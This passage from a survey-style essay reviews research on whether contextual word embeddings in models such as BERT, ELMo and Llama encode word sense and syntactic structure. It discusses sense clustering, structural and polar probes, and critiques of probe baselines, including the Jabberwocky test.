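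A labelling score counts every error equally, even though confusing the animal and meat senses of "chicken" is a smaller mistake than confusing the animal and sports senses of "bat". Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, compared the distances between senses in BERT with human judgements. In their study, 105 undergraduates arranged the senses of a word on a screen, placing more closely related senses nearer together. Across 32 words, these arrangements had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the distances between BERT's sense centroids, against 0.062 for randomly generated arrangements. Unrelated senses of a word were also farther apart than related ones in both the students' arrangements and BERT's embeddings.

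Nair and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the senses of 401 words from BERT's vectors. It reached an average F1 of 0.757, while always choosing the commonest sense scored 0.441. The difference looks enormous, but their version of F1 is hard on the guess. They scored each sense separately and weighted the scores by frequency, so every sense that the guess never chooses gets zero. If the commonest sense accounts for a share p of a word's occurrences, always choosing it scores

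2p² / (1 + p)

A score of 0.441 therefore means being right about 59% of the time. The classifier's lead in plain accuracy is probably closer to 20 points than to 32. The evaluation also excluded words that appear in the corpus with only one sense, which makes the guess less accurate than it would be on ordinary text.

### Meaning before any context

In a model's input table, different words are grouped by meaning. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* sorted the 50,265 static embeddings of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, into 200 clusters. Its two authors set aside 74 clusters of items such as symbols and word fragments, and judged that 67 of the remaining 126 were clearly grouped by meaning. One contains "smell", "scent" and "aroma", and another "split", "divided" and "separated". Spelling and grammar also affect the clusters. Colours and flavours form two groups, one capitalised and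 one not, and a group of unpleasant events ("destroyed", "arrested", "attacked") consists of words ending in "-ed".

People can find a theme in almost any list of words, so the study added a statistical test. It used published ratings of words for pleasantness, concreteness, tabooness, the age at which people learn them, and how closely their form resembles their meaning. It compared the ratings in each cluster with those in 100,000 random samples of the same size, and counted a cluster as sensitive to a rating if its values had less than about a 1 in 20,000 probability of occurring by chance. Of the 200 clusters, 73 were sensitive to at least one rating, 60 of them to concreteness. Testing five ratings on 200 clusters would produce only about 0.05 false positives, so chance does not explain the result.

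The clusters may not reflect meaning alone. The paper warns that a cluster may follow some property that merely correlates with a rating, but considers it implausible that spelling and grammar alone could explain the results. That seems too confident for concreteness ratings. Adverbs are seldom concrete, so a cluster of every adverb ending in "-ly" could pass the test even if the embeddings captured nothing about what the adverbs mean. Groupings such as "smell" with "scent" are better evidence that embeddings group by meaning.

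In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) estimated how much of the final meaning is already present in BERT's static embedding table. They trained probes to recognise 34 classes of meaning, such as food, disease and organization, and tested them on words outside the training set. "Apple", for example, belongs to the class organization in "Apple stock rises" and to food in "Apple juice is healthy". The probes reached an F1 of 0.652 from BERT's static embeddings and almost 0.85 from its top layers. They reached 0.680 from GloVe, an older static model, and only 0.267 from random vectors.

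By this measure, about two thirds of the improvement over random vectors is present before attention adds any context. The comparison is rough because the scoring differs slightly. For contextual embeddings, a pairing of word and class counts as correct if the probe is right in at least half of the sentences. The classes are also broad, and it is easier to tell from "malaria" alone that it names a disease than to tell from "bank" alone which sense of the word is meant.

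*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) compared 128 occurrences of each word in Llama 3.2-1B and found that words with less information in their static embeddings vary more from sentence to sentence. This fits Ethayarajh's finding that the vectors for "the" and "of" vary unusually widely, though these words have few distinct meanings.

### Different words with the same meaning

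Contextual embeddings are a harder test than a static table, because a word's other occurrences can crowd out its synonyms. Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Lost in Context?*, used texts with 273,815 sense-labelled tokens to compare three kinds of pairs: the same word in the same sense, different words in the same sense, and random words. "Levels", "layers" and "strata", for example, can all refer to depth in an abstract sense. These are the average cosine similarities in the last layer of four of their seven models:

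| Model | Same word, same sense | Different words, same sense | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In BERT, the similarity between synonyms (0.62) is three quarters of the way from that of random pairs (0.47) to that of pairs that share both word and sense. This suggests that the choice of word matters little once the meaning is fixed, but some of the gap between random pairs and synonyms must come from similarities other than meaning. Random pairs usually differ in part of speech and topic as well as meaning, while synonyms such as "levels", "layers" and "strata" are all plural nouns.

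The table also omits the most important comparison, between uses of the same word in different senses. If such pairs of uses of "bank" had an average similarity of 0.65 in BERT, word identity would outweigh meaning, while an average of 0.50 would indicate the reverse. Wang and Zhang's reported averages are compatible with either result.

In *To Word Senses and Beyond*, Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024) tried to recover synonyms by clustering. They used BERT Large to compute vectors for 52,997 occurrences of 1,560 nouns from SemCor. They divided each noun's occurrences into groups, averaged the vectors in each group, and then clustered the averages across all nouns. Ideally, "trial" would appear in one cluster with "test" and in another for the legal proceeding.

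The best version of this two-step method scored an F1 of 0.66 against WordNet, only slightly above the 0.61 from putting each noun in its own cluster. That baseline scores well because 88% of meanings in this data occur with only one noun. The remaining 12%, where at least two nouns share a meaning, are a fairer test. On these, the two-step method scored 0.62 and one cluster per noun scored 0.50. A method that divided every noun perfectly into senses but never joined two nouns would score only 0.56, so the two-step method's extra points must come from synonyms whose vectors lie close together.

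Liétard and colleagues then checked a sample of the clusters by hand. Of the clusters with two nouns, 42% consisted of synonyms, 24% of near-synonyms such as "duty" and "task", 26% of words that were merely related, and 8% of unrelated words. Of the clusters with four or more nouns, only 17% consisted of synonyms, while 48% consisted of merely related words, like "dirt", "sand" and "mud" or "man" and "woman". Closeness between different words therefore reflects topic and association as well as shared meaning. The best results came from layers 14 to 17 of the model's 24, so examining only the last layer could miss some of this structure.

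These results are consistent with the same-word neighbour counts from Qwen3-8B, because synonyms can be much closer than random words and still be farther away than other occurrences of the word itself. But the synonym results and the neighbour counts come from different models, and none of these studies counted same-word and synonym neighbours in the same sample.

### Left-to-right models, layer by layer

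Most of these experiments used BERT. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, examined three left-to-right models. For about 160 words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", they wrote one sentence for each of two meanings and measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the word's two vectors at every layer. The figures for GPT-2 are means and the others are medians:

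| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The two uses are farthest apart in the middle layers and then partly come back together. Words with related senses, like "mouse" for the animal and the computer device, follow the same pattern. The models' next-word predictions differ most between uses in the late layers, so the reduced distance doesn't mean the models have lost the distinction. Scott and colleagues also cite Ma and colleagues (2025), who worked in English and Chinese, corrected for anisotropy and found a similar rise and fall in the Llama and Qwen families. The best layer varied between families.

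It is less clear that these distances measure sense. As a control, the researchers compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the median distance was 0.22 for these pairs and 0.55 for the ambiguous words, so word order alone can't explain the result. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, while the sentences for the two meanings of "bank" share few. Two uses of "bank" in the same sense would also be some distance apart in unrelated sentences, and the study didn't include such pairs.

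The problem appears in one of its own examples, which contrasts "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In a left-to-right model, "river" comes too late to affect the vector for "bank" in the first sentence, so something else must separate the two "bank" vectors. In other pairs the informative words do come first, as in "wireless mouse".

*Everyone Was Right* (2026) offers a better way to separate a word's use from its context. It studied six left-to-right models on words that occur in two classes, keeping the token the same and varying only the preceding text. The study fitted a map from the preceding word's vector to the word's own vector, and used it to predict the effect of context if it carried over in the same way for every word. At the deepest layer, this carry-over accounted for only 8% to 21% of the word-specific difference between the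 two uses. The rest required processing that depended on the word. So these models seem to do more than add the same traces of context to every token, though the resulting representations need not match dictionary senses.

### Sense or surroundings

The senses of a word usually differ in more than meaning. *Language, Context, and Geometry in Neural Networks*, a set of notes by Coenen, Reif and colleagues on their study, shows that the two main clusters in a map of BERT's embeddings of "walk" are nouns and verbs. That division could be entirely grammatical. Their map of "class" is harder to explain this way, because social classes, school classes and mathematical equivalence classes are all nouns. Nair and colleagues ruled out part of speech as an explanation by comparing nouns only with nouns and verbs only with verbs, and Liétard and colleagues did so by using only nouns. The sense-labelling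 score of 71.1 comes with a most-frequent-sense baseline but no separate result for senses that share a part of speech.

A word's position in the sentence can also produce clusters. In BERT's first layer, the vectors of "happy" form a spiral ordered by the word's position. Wang and Zhang found that in the last layer, the vectors of words at the start of a sentence are unusually similar to each other. They then used the distance between two occurrences of a word to predict whether both had the same sense. The accuracy was 67.9% for most pairs but only 53.5% when both words came first in their sentences. Putting quotation marks around the sentences raised the lower figure to 61.9%, although quotation marks hardly change what a word means.

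Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024), in *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, found that probes for word sense worked well in BERT's middle and upper layers on short sentences like "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", where the ambiguous word is always second. On longer and more varied sentences, accuracy was about the same at every layer. Vijayakumar and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven frequency of the senses in that data. A probe that always chose the most common sense would also have the same accuracy at every layer, so the results on longer sentences give little evidence either way.

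The hardest confound to remove is the neighbouring words. "Bank" near "river" and "bank" near "loan" differ in both meaning and neighbours. Zhao and colleagues estimated how well a probe could do from neighbours alone. They gave every word a random vector and represented each token by the average over its sentence. These averages contain no information about meaning beyond which words occur together, yet a probe still reached an F1 of 0.630 with them. Averages of static fastText vectors reached 0.707. BERT's top layers scored well above both, so they encode more than an average of the words in the sentence. But most of the benefit of context came from a few words on either side, and in "The Azande speak Zande", the word "speak" is enough to mark "Zande" as a language.

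Coenen and colleagues changed words' surroundings by joining 25,096 pairs of sentences with "and". Each pair used the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach". In the last layer, the share of words closer to the centroid of the wrong sense rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Adding a random sentence had no such effect. The meaning of "went" in the first sentence doesn't change when an unrelated clause follows it, so the shift in its vector comes from the nearby words, not from a change in sense. Still, over 90% of the words stayed closer to the right centroid.

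*Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context* (Garcia, 2021) controls for the sentence a word appears in. It uses sentences for 57 ambiguous words in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Galician, and puts a synonym and an unrelated word in the same slot as each ambiguous word. For one sense of "coach", the sentences are "We're going to the airport by coach", "by bus" and "by bicycle". Another sentence, "They had to travel everywhere by bus", uses "bus" in a different context. If embeddings group by meaning, "coach" should be closer to "bus" in this other sentence than to "bicycle" in the airport sentence.

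The best monolingual models distinguished the senses of ambiguous words well when the contexts differed, but they placed words with different meanings very close together when the sentences were similar. Garcia concludes that the models rely heavily on context. This weakens the claim that different words group by meaning, since much of the closeness between "coach" and "bus" in ordinary text could come from the similar sentences they appear in. The result doesn't show whether the similarity between "coach" and "bicycle" comes from the topic of travel, the grammatical slot or the shared surrounding words.

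### Shades of meaning

BERT's vectors resemble a dictionary's fixed list of senses when a word's meanings are unrelated, but not when they are related. If the vectors followed such a list, we would expect a separate cluster for each sense, with few occurrences between clusters and no meaningful order within them. The classifier that Nair and colleagues trained scored 0.992 on pairs of unrelated senses and 0.752 on pairs of related ones. All the senses of the verb "cover" that they examined were related, and most of them blended together on the map. Vijayakumar and colleagues cite similar findings by Yenicelik and colleagues (2020), who described regions of meaning in BERT that pass smoothly into one another.

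Overlap alone is weak evidence against a fixed list of senses. Separate senses could overlap because context makes each vary, or because the dictionary draws distinctions that even people struggle to apply. The labelled data that Wang and Zhang used has 58 senses for "take", and Garcia notes that the best human scores on some tests of related senses are only about 80%.

The pattern of the errors is more informative. The classifier was more likely to confuse two senses if the students had judged them to be closely related, with a correlation of 0.649 across 20 words. A list of senses gives no reason to expect this, because it shows only that two senses differ and not by how much. Dictionary makers could add degrees of relatedness to the list, as Nair and colleagues recommend, but that would not explain the map of "die", where occurrences fall along a scale within a single sense. A longer list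 could split that sense by the number of deaths, but any dividing line would be arbitrary. However, the scale comes from one annotated map, and the sentences along it probably also differ in the numbers and nouns they contain.

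## The case that embeddings encode syntactic structure

A single linear map can recover most of a sentence's grammatical structure from the embeddings of its words. Hewitt and Manning (2019) showed this for ELMo and BERT in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, and later studies extended the finding to other languages and much larger models. Without such a map, however, a token's nearest neighbours depend far more on which word it is than on its role in the sentence.

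### Dependency trees

A dependency tree describes a sentence as a set of attachments between words. One word is the root, and every other word attaches to another word, called its head, with a label such as "subject" or "object". In "The bank raised fees yesterday", the root is "raised". "Bank" attaches to it as subject, "fees" as object and "yesterday" as a modifier, while "the" attaches to "bank".

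Each attachment is an edge of the tree, and the tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. "Bank" is at distance 1 from "raised" and distance 2 from "fees". "The" is at distance 3 from "fees", because the path runs through "bank" and "raised".

Words that are next to each other in a sentence can be far apart in its syntax tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion post to Hewitt and Manning's paper, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" comes just before "was", but the two are four edges apart. The chef is the one who is out of food, and "chef" is only one edge from "was" despite the five words between them.

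Anyone who knows the tree distance between every pair of words in a sentence can redraw its tree by linking the words at distance 1. The distances don't show which of two linked words is the head.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning asked whether distances between embeddings could reproduce tree distances. They didn't expect this of the whole embedding, which has to hold many other kinds of information, so they looked for a part of the space where it was true. Their probe is a matrix B that maps every embedding into a new space, where the squared distance between words i and j is

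d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The same B has to work for every sentence. Training adjusts it to bring these squared distances close to the tree distances in hand-parsed text, by minimising

loss = Σ over sentences of (1/n²) Σ over i, j of |tree distance(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

Here n is the number of words in the sentence. A sentence has n² pairs of words, so dividing by n² stops long sentences from dominating.

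To turn the predicted distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning joined up all the words using the links with the smallest total distance. They then counted how many of the true edges this tree contained, ignoring labels and directions. They also calculated the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. These are the results on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed sentences:

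| Source of the tree | Correct edges | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Link each word to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's input vectors, no context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Input vectors averaged with those nearby | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| Input vectors passed through an untrained layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

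Linking each word to the next gets almost half the edges right, so a score of 50% is no evidence of syntax. The most informative baseline is the untrained layer, which is the same size as a layer of ELMo and mixes information from the whole sentence, but has random weights. The probe scores 17 points higher on ELMo's trained layer than on the untrained layer, and 23 points higher on BERT-large. The probe had the same training in each case, so the difference must come from what the models learned.

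A second probe uses the squared length of Bh to predict each word's depth, which is its distance from the root of the parse tree. On layer 16 of BERT-large, it identified the correct root in 90.1% of sentences. Depth also provides the missing direction of each link, since the deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

Accuracy stopped improving once the map B had 64 to 128 output dimensions, far fewer than the 1,024 in BERT-large's embeddings. We can't infer from this how much of the embeddings' variance is syntactic, because a few dimensions can account for a large or tiny share of it.

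These scores are also specific to the layers, scheme of grammar and kind of text tested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim of linear encoding is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and data. By that standard, "BERT encodes syntax" is incomplete because it specifies only the model.

### Why squared distance suits a tree

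Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but couldn't say why. Coenen and colleagues gave a geometric reason. Suppose that every edge of the tree has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Put the root at zero, and place each other word one unit from its head in the direction of the edge between them. "The bank raised fees yesterday" has four edges, so it needs four coordinates:

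- "raised": (0, 0, 0, 0)
- "bank": (1, 0, 0, 0)
- "the": (1, 1, 0, 0)
- "fees": (0, 0, 1, 0)
- "yesterday": (0, 0, 0, 1)

Subtracting "fees" from "the" gives (1, 1, −1, 0), whose squared length is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the same as the tree distance. For "fees" and "yesterday", the difference is (0, 0, 1, −1) and the squared length is 2, which is also the tree distance. This works for every pair of words in any tree, because each edge on the path between them contributes a 1 or −1 to the difference and every other edge contributes 0. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length is therefore the number of edges on the path.

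Plain distance can't match the tree distances exactly, even for this short sentence. "Bank" and "fees" would have to be 2 apart and "raised" 1 from each, which puts "raised" exactly halfway between them. By the same argument, "raised" would also lie halfway between "bank" and "yesterday". "Fees" and "yesterday" would then be at the same point, although their tree distance is 2. Coenen and colleagues also prove that for any power of distance below the square, some tree has no exact layout.

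Placing each word a random unit step from its head would give almost the right distances, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A network therefore wouldn't need a separate direction for every edge.

The argument shows that a simple layout exists, but it doesn't show that BERT learned it. After the probe transforms BERT-large's embeddings, the average squared length of a dependency edge is about 1.2 for some grammatical relations and 2.5 for others, whereas in the ideal layout it would be 1 for all of them. Coenen and colleagues suspect that this variation is more than noise, and that BERT represents something about these relations that a dependency tree leaves out.

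### A projection trained without trees

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, trained a projection without any parse trees, whereas the structural probe learns from sentences that people have already parsed. They trained it on sentences with the same structure but different words, to bring words with the same role close together, whatever the words were.

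They began with 150,000 sentences from Wikipedia and used BERT to write six variants of each. Working from left to right, they hid one content word at a time and replaced it with a random choice from BERT's 30 most likely candidates, keeping the part of speech. Most function words, such as "the" and "in", stayed the same. For example, "participated in the 'great debate'" became "figured in the 'coming showdown'". Many variants make little sense, but words in the same position should have the same grammatical role.

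Next, they computed ELMo vectors for these sentences and took pairs of words from each. They represented a pair by the difference between its two projected vectors, f(x) − f(y), where f is a linear map from 2,048 numbers to 75. Training compared three such differences. A came from one sentence, P from the corresponding words in a variant of it, and N from a sentence with a different origin. The loss to minimise was

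loss = e^d(A, P) / (e^d(A, P) + e^d(A, N))

where d is cosine distance. The loss falls as A moves closer to P and away from N. To make the task hard, Ravfogel and colleagues chose as N the closest pair to A among those in the same batch that came from a different sentence.

They then used t-SNE to plot 15,000 content words from ordinary sentences, coloured by dependency label. With the original ELMo vectors, most labels didn't form a single cluster, except those tied to one part of speech, such as the labels for adjectives and numbers. After the projection, the labels separated more neatly, and direct objects and the objects of prepositions formed fairly distinct groups. Some labels split into several clusters. For example, adjectives that modify subjects moved apart from those that modify objects.

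To measure the change, they divided the vectors into clusters with k-means and calculated purity, the share of a cluster's members that have its most common label:

| Number of clusters | Average purity before | Average purity after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.6% | 24.3% |
| 20 | 26.8% | 33.4% |
| 40 | 32.6% | 42.1% |
| 80 | 36.4% | 48.0% |

Purity tends to rise with the number of clusters, since smaller clusters are more likely to be uniform, so the useful comparison is between the two columns at the same number of clusters. The improvement is under 2 points with ten clusters and nearly 12 with 80. This fits the plots, because ten clusters are too few for labels that have split into several groups. Even with 80 clusters, about half of an average cluster's members have a label other than its most common one, so the labels are less cleanly separated than they look in the plots.

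The nearest neighbours changed much more. For each of 400,000 content words in ordinary text, Ravfogel and colleagues found the closest other vector and checked whether it had the same dependency label and whether it was the same word:

| Model | Same label, before | Same label, after | Same word, before | Same word, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 58.0% | 69.9% | 73.6% | 28.4% |
| BERT-large | 54.9% | 68.1% | 82.9% | 31.9% |

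Before the projection, the nearest neighbour of "director" in "the mint's director" was another occurrence of "director". Afterwards, it was "mother" in "jetley's mother", which is also a possessed noun at the start of a sentence.

Before the projection, the closest vector usually belongs to the same word, which supports the word-identity hypothesis. Words tend to recur in the same role, so this neighbour will often have the same label too, which makes a raw match in labels poor evidence of syntactic organisation. For parts of speech with the most varied roles, the match in ELMo's original vectors was only 50.9%, compared with 67.1% after the projection. ELMo's vectors clearly contained information about roles, but it had little effect on which vectors were neighbours until the projection removed much of the information about words.

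This information came from ELMo's own training. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained the projection on vectors from an untrained ELMo, only 46.1% of neighbours shared a label, fewer than with the trained ELMo's original vectors.

A parsing experiment allows a rough comparison between the 75 projected numbers and the 75 directions in which ELMo's vectors vary most. A parser trained on 500 sentences attached and labelled 83% of words correctly using the projected numbers, and 79% using the directions of greatest variance. Those directions therefore contain a good deal of syntax, though less than 75 numbers can hold. With only 50 training sentences, the scores were 61% and 55%, but a parser given only correct part-of-speech tags got 60%.

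The training method has a weakness, because corresponding words share their position in the sentence and most of the function words around them, as well as their role. The projection could partly have learned to group words that come early or follow "the". Subjects usually come early in English, so such grouping would also raise the number of matching labels.

### The same relations in different languages

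Word order and function words vary between languages, so a probe that works in a language it wasn't trained on is better evidence of abstract structure. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) ran this test on a version of BERT trained on 104 languages, using structural probes trained on 11 of them, including Arabic, Chinese, Finnish and Indonesian.

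A probe trained and tested on the same language recovered 76.8% of syntax tree edges on average, compared with 52.9% for an untrained model. A probe trained on the other ten languages recovered 70.4%. Transfer was worst for Chinese, at 51.3%, only 7 points above the better baseline.

French adjectives can come before or after the noun, so French was a good test of whether probes rely on word order. Probes trained on languages that nearly always put the adjective first found 84% of the links between French nouns and the adjectives before them, and 86% of the links to adjectives after them. A probe that had only learned the usual order would have done much worse on adjectives that follow the noun.

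Chi and colleagues also looked for types of grammatical relation, such as subject or object, which the structural probe is not trained on. They mapped the vectors for each word and its head into a 32-dimensional syntactic space, subtracted one from the other, and plotted the differences with t-SNE. English and French examples of the same relation fell into the same clusters, which largely matched the labels in Universal Dependencies. With an untrained model, the clusters formed around particular words instead, such as one for English "for" and another for French "pour".

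Individual word vectors mostly fail to cluster by role, but the differences between them do cluster by relation. Part of speech probably explains some of this. If articles and adjectives occupy separate regions, the difference between a noun and its article will look unlike the difference between a noun and its adjective, even without any analysis of the sentence. Consistent with this, the major groups still appeared when Chi and colleagues replaced the probe's map with the directions of greatest variance.

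Subjects and objects form separate clusters even though both usually link a noun to a verb, so part of speech can't explain the separation, but word order might. Phrases such as "in the morning", which are neither subjects nor objects, generally joined the subjects when they came near the start of a sentence and the objects when they came later. Articles at the start of a sentence also had their own cluster. The clusters therefore seem to reflect both grammatical relations and position. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the agreement with Universal Dependencies by eye, and that transfer between some languages may work well because they share many word pieces.

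### Angles for the type of relation

The structural probe can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because distances have no direction or labels. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) introduces a polar probe that also uses angles. The distance between two words shows whether they are linked, as in the structural probe, and the direction from one to the other shows the type of link.

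If s = hᵢ − hⱼ is the difference between two linked words, training tries to make Bs point the same way for every subject link, and at right angles to this for every object link. It adds a second term to the structural probe's loss:

loss = structural loss + 10 × average of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

The average is over pairs of links, s and s′, and t is 1 if both links have the same type and 0 if not. To label a new link, the researchers compare its direction with the average direction for each type. A link that points the opposite way has its head at the other end.

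They first measured how often two links of the same type have more similar directions than two links of different types, where chance is 50%. The polar probe scored 95%, compared with 50% when they trained it on an untrained model. The original embeddings, with no probe, scored 80%. They attribute this score to the clustering of parts of speech, which probably also explains much of the multilingual result. The structural probe scored 74%, lower than the original embeddings, so its map slightly obscures the type of relation.

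On the stricter test, which requires an edge, its direction and its label all to be correct, the polar probe scored 70.2% on BERT-large, 62.9% on Llama 2 7B and 60.6% on Mistral 7B. BERT-large scored highest despite having about a twentieth as many parameters as either of the other models.

One possible reason is that Llama and Mistral are left-to-right models, so their vector for "bank" in "The bank raised fees" can't mark it as the subject of "raised". Only the vectors for "raised" and later words can record the link. The polar probe may still find the link because it uses the vectors of both words, but BERT can record it in either vector. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) extends the method from grammar to structures of meaning, so this way of encoding links may not be specific to syntax.

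### Recent models

The best test of recent models looks for grammatical distinctions that the probe's training trees don't contain. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 left-to-right models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then applied the probes to 1,000 sets of three questions, such as:

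- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

In all three questions, the person eating is one edge away from the verb "eat" or "ate". If the probes recovered only the tree distances they had learned, the two words would be equally far apart each time. But in most layers of every model, they were closer together in the "think" question than in the "see" question, and farther apart in the "expect" question than in the "see" question. The differences were modest, about 5% to 20% of the distance in the "see" question.

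Chen and Chin predicted this from phase theory, a part of Chomsky's later work that treats certain clauses as closed units. "He ate" is a complete clause with its own tense, so its parts should hold together more tightly. Chen and Chin argue that no account based on word order could explain differences in opposite directions.

However, two separate surface effects might explain these distances. In the "expect" question, "to" stands between "him" and "eat", which could lengthen the distance between them. In ordinary text, "he" is nearly always the subject of a nearby verb, while "him" is usually an object, so a probe might place "he" closer to "ate" for that reason alone.

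A further experiment makes this less likely. Chen and Chin replaced the model's vector for the first verb, such as "think", with the vector for a verb from another type of question, and left the rest of the text unchanged. In 8 of the 13 models, the distance between subject and verb then moved in the opposite direction from the distance between "what" and the subject, as the theory predicts. Word forms and word order can't explain this shift, because they stayed the same. The predicted pattern didn't appear in the other five models.

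Hierarchical structure still seems harder to recover than properties of single words. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review that covers 147 studies using probes, reports a regression on 1,577 accuracy scores. Scores were about 0.12 higher for part of speech and other properties of words, and about 0.06 lower for hierarchical structure. Left-to-right models didn't differ significantly from other models.

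### Trees for nonsense sentences

Syntactic probes may partly rely on what words mean. If a sentence contains "bank", "raised" and "fees", a reader can reasonably guess that the bank raised the fees, even without any information about grammar. Linguists separate grammar from meaning with sentences such as Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense.

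Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, built a test of this kind and named it after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They took parsed English sentences and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had normal English endings. "The bank raised fees yesterday" might become "The sprock gramped fleems yesterday". The parse tree stays the same, and a reader can still tell that "sprock" is the subject of "gramped". They trained the probes on normal text and used the invented words only in the test.

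Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used two probes, the structural probe and the perceptron probe. The perceptron probe is a simple parser of the same size as the structural probe, and comes from their earlier work with Williams, Valvoda and colleagues, *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*. It is designed to predict only the edges, not all the distances. In that earlier work, it found more edges than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but did worse on a second measure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell therefore scored each probe on what it was designed to predict.

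Both probes did worse on the invented words with all three models tested (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2). The share of edges that the perceptron probe found fell by 15.4 percentage points on average. It still beat every baseline, and with BERT it remained 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that used only each word and its position.

The structural probe lost more of its advantage. Its main competitor was a baseline that ignores the words and gives every sentence of the same length the same tree, built from the most common edges. BERT's lead in rank correlation fell from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%), and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017 (77%). GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

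The percentages look dramatic partly because the initial leads were small. Even on normal text, a baseline with no access to the words achieved most of the correlation. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell note that a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without labels or directions, and some are far more common than others. Adding labels and directions raises the number to over a billion. The polar probe's labelled scores are therefore harder to reach by guessing, which answers this part of the criticism.

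Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that existing probes use meaning as well as grammar, and that people shouldn't cite them as evidence about syntax alone. They don't conclude that BERT lacks syntax. The probes weren't trained on invented words, so the drop in performance on sentences containing them may be a failure of the probes and not of the models. A fair test would train the probes on such sentences too, but the researchers didn't have enough invented words to do this.

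The test may also remove more than meaning. Real verbs have grammatical properties, such as whether they take an object, that a reader cannot know for "gramp". Some of the lost accuracy could therefore reflect missing grammatical knowledge about particular words. The models also have to process strings they have rarely or never seen, which could make all their vectors less reliable. The 15.4-point drop is best read as an upper limit on how much this probe's edge score depended on meaning.

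The closest thing to a reply is Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, who tested the structural and polar probes on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. They measured each word's surprisal, which is high when the model considers the word improbable in its context:

surprisal = −log p(word | context)

Surprisal had little effect on whether the probes found an edge. The researchers infer that probes should cope better with nonsense than with long or deeply nested sentences. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study included no invented words, and an improbable real word still has a familiar meaning and grammar, so the study doesn't overturn the Jabberwocky result.

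It did find a different weakness in the probes, which tend to link words that are close together in the text. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe often linked the verb to "cabinet" as well as "keys", and wrong trees outnumbered right ones. For edges ten levels down in the tree, the probes did about as well as the embeddings with no probe.

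The companion post to Hewitt and Manning's paper had been more encouraging, showing four sentences in which BERT-large kept subject and verb close despite the nouns between them. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Diego-Simón and colleagues, who tested 80,000 generated sentences and found the problem somewhat milder in a masked model, the same type as BERT-large.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell warned that a single average can hide such failures, because many easy edges outweigh a few hard ones. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) addresses the same problem by scoring each relation type separately, using text with 42 types.

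Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several explanations for the bias towards nearby words. The training text is strongly skewed towards links between adjacent words, so the probe may learn to favour them. The model might also encode distant links in a way that no linear map can recover, or it might parse the sentence wrongly. They recommend training the probes on more sentences with distant links, which would test the first explanation.

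## The case that meaning and syntax are stored side by side

A single embedding can hold both meaning and syntax, because a vector can be the sum of several components. If the component for syntax points in a different direction from the component for meaning, a linear map can extract or remove either one with little effect on the other. On this view, embeddings encode both meaning and syntax, in proportions that may differ from layer to layer.

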